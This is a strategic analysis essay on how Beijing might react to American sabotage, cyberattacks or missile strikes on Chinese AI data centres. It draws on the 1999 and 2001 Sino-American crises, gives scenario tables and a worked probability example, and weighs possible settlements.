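Optimists can argue that Beijing is habitually restrained in crises. Chinese citizens died in both of these, yet China's leaders chose to protest and bargain. Swaine, in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, finds the same pattern in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954, 1958 and 1995–96, when Beijing used carefully limited means for limited, usually political ends. He links this pattern to a Chinese maxim, *youli, youli, youjie*, which roughly means struggling on just grounds, to one's advantage and with restraint.

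Pessimists can argue that China settled because the harm looked accidental, limited and over. Swaine's study also supports them. Beijing has sometimes escalated suddenly and out of proportion. Most often, its leaders did so because they saw a threat to their survival, as in Korea, or to China's territory, or because they wanted to prevent a larger war. He also thinks negotiators were able to break the 1999 and 2001 disputes into small, solvable questions because each dispute concerned a single incident.

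Both readings predict that China will hold back after an accident, so the 2001 collision can't show which is right. The bombing can show this only to the extent that China's leaders thought it was deliberate.

### How much is the 1999 case worth?

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what the leaders believed. "Restraint" here means that China does not attack American forces or territory, whether with missiles or with destructive hacking. Trade bans, military exercises and suspended talks still count as restraint. There are two hypotheses:

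- H1, steady restraint: China holds back after any limited attack with probability 0.9.
- H2, conditional restraint: China holds back with probability 0.9 if its leaders see a mistake, but only 0.3 if they see intent.

Suppose the two hypotheses start at even odds, and let q be the chance that the leaders saw intent in 1999. Under H2, the chance that China would hold back was 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q, which simplifies to 0.9 − 0.6q. China did hold back, so Bayes' rule puts the new probability of H1 at

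0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6q)

Based on that result, the last column of the table forecasts how China would respond to a new limited attack it knew was deliberate.

| Chance that leaders saw intent in 1999 (q) | Chance of restraint in 1999 under H2 | Probability of H1 afterwards | Forecast of restraint after a deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 54% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 65% | 69% |
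| 1 | 0.30 | 75% | 75% |

The top row also describes the 2001 collision. Since the leaders almost certainly saw no intent, their restraint leaves the odds where they started.

The value of q for 1999 depends on whose intent counts. Several Chinese leaders probably suspected somebody in the CIA or the US military, so q might be 0.5 or higher if any American plot counts. If only a decision by the president counts, q was probably 0.2 or lower. An attack that Washington acknowledged would be a presidential decision, so the lower figure is the better guide. With that figure, the bombing raises the forecast of restraint by only about two percentage points.

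The forecast depends less on q than on how likely China would be to hold back if H2 were true and its leaders believed the attack was deliberate. Neither crisis lets us estimate that probability. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 while keeping q at 0.2 raises the forecast from 62 to 76 per cent. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.7 instead raises the forecast only to 69 per cent. A single clear case of China responding to a deliberate attack would therefore help more than better evidence about what Jiang believed in 1999. The closest candidates are the hacking operations that China blamed on the NSA in 2025, but those caused no reported destruction.

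The example also treats all limited attacks alike. Beijing would surely distinguish between a corrupted file and a bombed building, so the three scenarios below treat different kinds of attack separately. In the tables, "record" means China did something similar in 1999, 2001 or a later dispute. "Extrapolated" means the step fits China's known aims and means but has no close precedent, and "unknown" means the evidence does not favour any answer.

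### Covert sabotage

A large training run fails at a data centre in China after somebody tampers with its cooling system. Washington denies any part in it.

| Step | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | Engineers look for a fault and security officials look for an intruder, perhaps before the top leaders hear of it | Extrapolated |
| News and protest | The government says nothing, and censors delete rumours | Record: China hid its losses against India for eight months in 2020–21 |
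| Demands | None at first, then perhaps a public accusation with named suspects | Record: police in Harbin did this in 2025 |
| Pressure | Publicity and diplomatic protest | Record |
| | Secret retaliation | Unknown |
| Exits | China repairs the damage quietly, or asks Washington about it through the AI incident channel | Extrapolated |

This scenario most resembles the 1999 bombing, because Beijing would suspect part of the American state while Washington denied any intent. The higher values of q are therefore more relevant. Like the participants in RAND's cyberattack exercise, China's leaders would first need to find out who was responsible, and 48 hours would probably not be long enough.

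The United States could probably carry out one attack on China's AI infrastructure without provoking an open military response. But if China was still investigating the attack or retaliating in secret, American officials might wrongly conclude that it would tolerate more.

Sabotage can also leave lasting suspicion. Delaney suggests that an attacker could plant malicious code in its rival's AI, or claim to have done so, to stop the rival trusting its own models for sensitive work. After such a claim, Chinese engineers might take every unexplained fault for another American attack, and their leaders might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

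### An open cyberattack

American hackers disable several Chinese data centres. The president announces the operation and says it was necessary to stop a dangerous AI project.

| Step | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | The leaders meet, condemn the attack and summon the US ambassador, but do not take the president's call | Record: 1999 |
| News and protest | Police keep crowds away from American missions, while censors tolerate anger online | Record: 2001 |
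| Demands | End the operation, promise not to repeat it and pay for the damage | Extrapolated |
| Pressure | China suspends talks and restricts exports of rare earths | Record: 1999 and 2025 |
| | It disables American data centres in return | Extrapolated |
| Exits | The two governments exchange promises, perhaps after China has hit back | Unknown |

China's demands would have to differ from those of 1999. Asking for an investigation or the punishment of those responsible would make little sense after the president had claimed responsibility. Beijing would have more reason to ask whether the operation was over.

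Chinese export controls make restraint somewhat more likely, because they would let Xi do real harm to American industry without damaging computers. But they work slowly, and they would not show that China could defend its networks or retaliate with a cyberattack. China built its cyber forces after the embassy bombing to gain leverage over Washington, so its commanders would probably argue for using them.

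China's leaders might not think a cyberattack of similar size was enough. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist who wrote a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), points out that a country losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to itself in exchange for damaging its rival, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. If Washington had attacked because it feared falling behind, it might already have accepted that it would lose some data centres. China would then have a reason to threaten something Washington valued more.

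The power grid is an obvious possible target, but attacking it would be very dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The generals have not defined "sufficiently destructive", so Chinese hackers could not be sure how much damage they could do without provoking a nuclear response.

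There is roughly a 50% chance that China would answer an open cyberattack with a destructive one. Restraint would be more likely if the damage was brief and nobody died, and less likely if the attack spread to homes and hospitals.

### A missile strike on the mainland

American missiles destroy a data centre and kill some of the people working there. The president says that China was about to build superintelligence.

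| Step | Likely course | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | The leaders hold an emergency meeting and call for a session of the UN Security Council | Record: 1999 |
| | The PLA goes on alert and prepares to strike back | Extrapolated |
| News and protest | State media show the ruins and mourn the dead | Record: 1999 |
| | The government lets students march on American missions | Unknown |
| Demands | An end to the strikes, an admission of aggression and compensation | Extrapolated |
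| Pressure | Missiles hit an American base or data centre in Asia, as Hu Xijin proposed | Extrapolated |
| | China attacks targets in the United States | Unknown |
| Exits | Both sides stop after one exchange | Unknown |

On the first morning of the 1999 crisis, China's leaders made five decisions, none of which involved force. They had no good military option then but would have several now. Swaine reports that Chinese observers thought their leaders would avoid provocative escalation unless core interests were at stake, other approaches had failed and the provocation was extreme. A strike on the mainland would immediately threaten core interests and be an extreme provocation, and it might also persuade the leaders that other approaches were pointless.

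China's response might be quick and violent but still limited in its aims. In earlier crises, Swaine writes, Chinese leaders often escalated suddenly to shock an opponent into changing course. They apparently believed this would not lead to war if they followed parts of the *youli, youli, youjie* maxim. Xi could therefore order missiles fired at an American base and consider the matter closed. But Swaine finds that American leaders also tend to favor showing resolve early, because they think small steps look timid. If both governments tried to end the fighting with one hard strike, each would treat the other's strike as a reason to strike again.

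The PLA might also mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Swaine warns of this danger in a war over Taiwan, where limited American strikes on Chinese command posts could look like an attack on China's wider forces, including its nuclear ones. A strike on a data centre deep inside China could cause the same alarm, especially if it began with attacks on air defences. The B-2, which bombed the embassy, can carry nuclear or conventional weapons.

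Xi's personal power could help or hinder a settlement. When Swaine was writing, no single leader dominated the party, and he thought this encouraged caution because weaker leaders would struggle to survive a major mistake. Xi's dominance removes that reason for caution. But Swaine notes that Mao and Deng had enough prestige to compromise on a principle without admitting it. Xi may have that freedom too, and could perhaps accept terms that would have ruined Jiang.

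China is more likely than not to use some force after an attack on its AI infrastructure. That judgement rests mainly on China's sudden escalations before 1990, its new weapons and the nature of the attack. The 1999 and 2001 crises add little to it, but they are more useful for predicting what Beijing would do before any decision to use force, such as holding an emergency meeting, issuing an angry statement and not answering the phone.

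### What could replace an apology?

A president who admitted ordering an attack could call it a mistake only if it hit the wrong target. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips, mistaking this for a race to superintelligence and preparing to sabotage it, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. If the United States bombed such a site and then discovered its error, it could apologise much as Clinton did, for choosing the wrong building. China would find that apology harder to accept, because the United States would still have meant to bomb a building on Chinese soil.

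If Washington stood by its choice of target, the two governments would need to find something else to exchange.

**A pledge not to repeat the attack** would answer China's most urgent worry. Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that both countries formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to settle the problem, and after an attack they would trust each other less. Mueller thinks promises work best when they bring continuing benefits that depend on good behaviour. China might therefore make its rare earth exports conditional on there being no further attacks, so that Washington would immediately lose something by breaking its word. The 2001 settlement is a discouraging precedent, since the United States refused to give up its surveillance flights even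 to get 24 of its people back.

**Compensation.** In 1999 Washington paid bereaved families without admitting liability, and it could do so again after a deliberate strike. It could also pay for damage to homes or a hospital. It is much less likely to pay for the data centre, because China could use the money to rebuild what the United States had destroyed, so compensation would not settle the dispute over the attack itself.

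**A mutual limit on AI** is the only substitute that deals with the reason for the attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories under a treaty, and compares this to the START nuclear treaties and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which navies destroyed some of their own ships. Beijing could tell its public that it had forced the Americans to stop too. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that shared dangers, such as AI that escapes its makers' control, could create conditions for cooperation.

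But the limit would have to bind Washington too, and Washington would accept that only if it had attacked because it feared anyone building superintelligence, including itself, rather than to win the race. China would also have already lost a data centre, so equal cuts would preserve its disadvantage. And Xi would have to let foreign inspectors into the surviving sites within months of an American attack, when he would have good reason to suspect them of choosing the next targets.

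**China could retaliate in kind** by hitting an American data centre and then declaring the matter closed. This would show resolve and might make it politically possible for Xi to stop. Iran did something similar in January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. It fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, no Americans died, and neither government escalated further. But within hours of the missile attack, a nervous Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people.

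Beijing and Washington would also have to agree on what counted as an equal response. Hitting an American-owned data centre elsewhere in Asia would harm a third country. A data centre in the United States would be a closer match for a site in mainland China, but any American president would find it hard not to respond to such an attack.

The most plausible settlement after an open attack would combine a pledge with some retaliation by China, in either order. The pledge would be easier to agree on before anyone else had died, but retaliation might make the pledge acceptable to Beijing.

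### Can sabotage stay limited?

Hendrycks and Khoja make the best case that it can. They regard a bid for superintelligence as a grave threat, so they see sabotaging it as self-defence rather than aggression. They say a worried government should begin with mild interference, explain what would bring something worse, and escalate only if its rival continues. It should direct its threats at especially dangerous practices, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. They argue that the threshold need not be exact, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never specified what would trigger its response.

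Delaney likewise thinks escalating step by step could communicate red lines and leave time to negotiate. According to 蕃新聞, the options Stokes discussed also escalate in steps, from diplomacy and intelligence to cyber operations and then strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the objection that threatening sabotage is dangerous. They argue that a race to superintelligence without any sabotage policy would be dangerous too, because frightened governments might attack anyway, with no agreed steps to slow them down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes such a race, but it concludes that both the race and a regime of threatened sabotage would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and it does not determine which would raise the risk more.

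Mazarr and Arnold give reasons to expect sabotage to escalate. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so a limited attack would leave most of the rival's AI intact. Neither would know when the critical moment had come, and each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Arnold describes how this could lead to a spiral. If each government expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Delaney adds that the victim might retaliate fiercely, particularly if it had publicly promised to.

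The crises of 1999 and 2001 support the critics, because both governments misread signals that were much clearer than a sabotaged training run would be. Many Chinese experts thought the embassy bombing was deliberate, and in 2001 the Americans needed days to learn China's terms for releasing the crew. A ladder of sabotage works only if the victim understands what each step means and believes that the attacker will stop.

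Hendrycks and Khoja are also wrong that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions by hardening its data centres and dismissing demands for talks. A peaceful government would protect its data centres after an attack too, and might well refuse to negotiate under attack. If American officials followed Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, they could take China's defensive measures as grounds for a further strike.

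Much depends on what leaders on both sides believe about AI. In the same volume as Mueller, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend itself reliably against one. If Xi agreed, he could regard the loss of a data centre as expensive but survivable, and would have less reason to escalate suddenly. An American president who agreed would have less reason to attack in the first place. Mueller argues that beliefs matter more here than the facts, so a war could still happen if Fearon is right but leaders disagree with him.

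A single act of secret sabotage could easily stay limited, but a campaign probably would not, because each new attack would give China better evidence of who was responsible and a stronger reason to stop the attacks. Mueller advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure or escalation.

### Lessons for the first days

**Washington should make contact early and not read too much into silence.** China is likely to leave calls unanswered until its leaders have agreed on a position, as in 2001, so American officials should expect a delay and work through the ambassador, the foreign ministry and people close to the leader at the same time, as Prueher did. If a Chinese data centre failed for unknown reasons and the United States was not responsible, Washington should say so quickly and offer technical help.

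Contact would help much less after a deliberate attack. An American official could say that the attack was over, but Beijing would have little reason to believe it. A false denial after covert sabotage would be worse than silence, because China might later find proof and distrust a true denial in the next crisis.

**The first public statement should leave out the terms of a settlement.** In 2001, public demands left both governments little room to compromise, whereas the terms China set out privately on 3 April still allowed a deal.

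This advice conflicts with what deters an attack. Mueller notes that public commitments make threats more believable. If Beijing promised now to retaliate for any strike on a data centre, Washington might be less likely to try one. But if Washington struck anyway, Xi would find it much harder to settle.

**Protest is probably a weak signal.** The marches Beijing allowed in 1999 did little to convince Washington, and preventing protests in 2001 was probably the more useful signal.

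Today the absence of street protests would be weaker evidence of what China's leaders intend, since Chinese police have prevented large anti-foreign protests for more than a decade. The nearest substitute is online censorship, which would be hard to interpret. If censors started deleting calls for revenge after an attack, the leaders might want to settle, or they might be hiding preparations for a strike. After an attack on the mainland, the movements of Chinese missile units would be far better evidence than anything on the streets or online.
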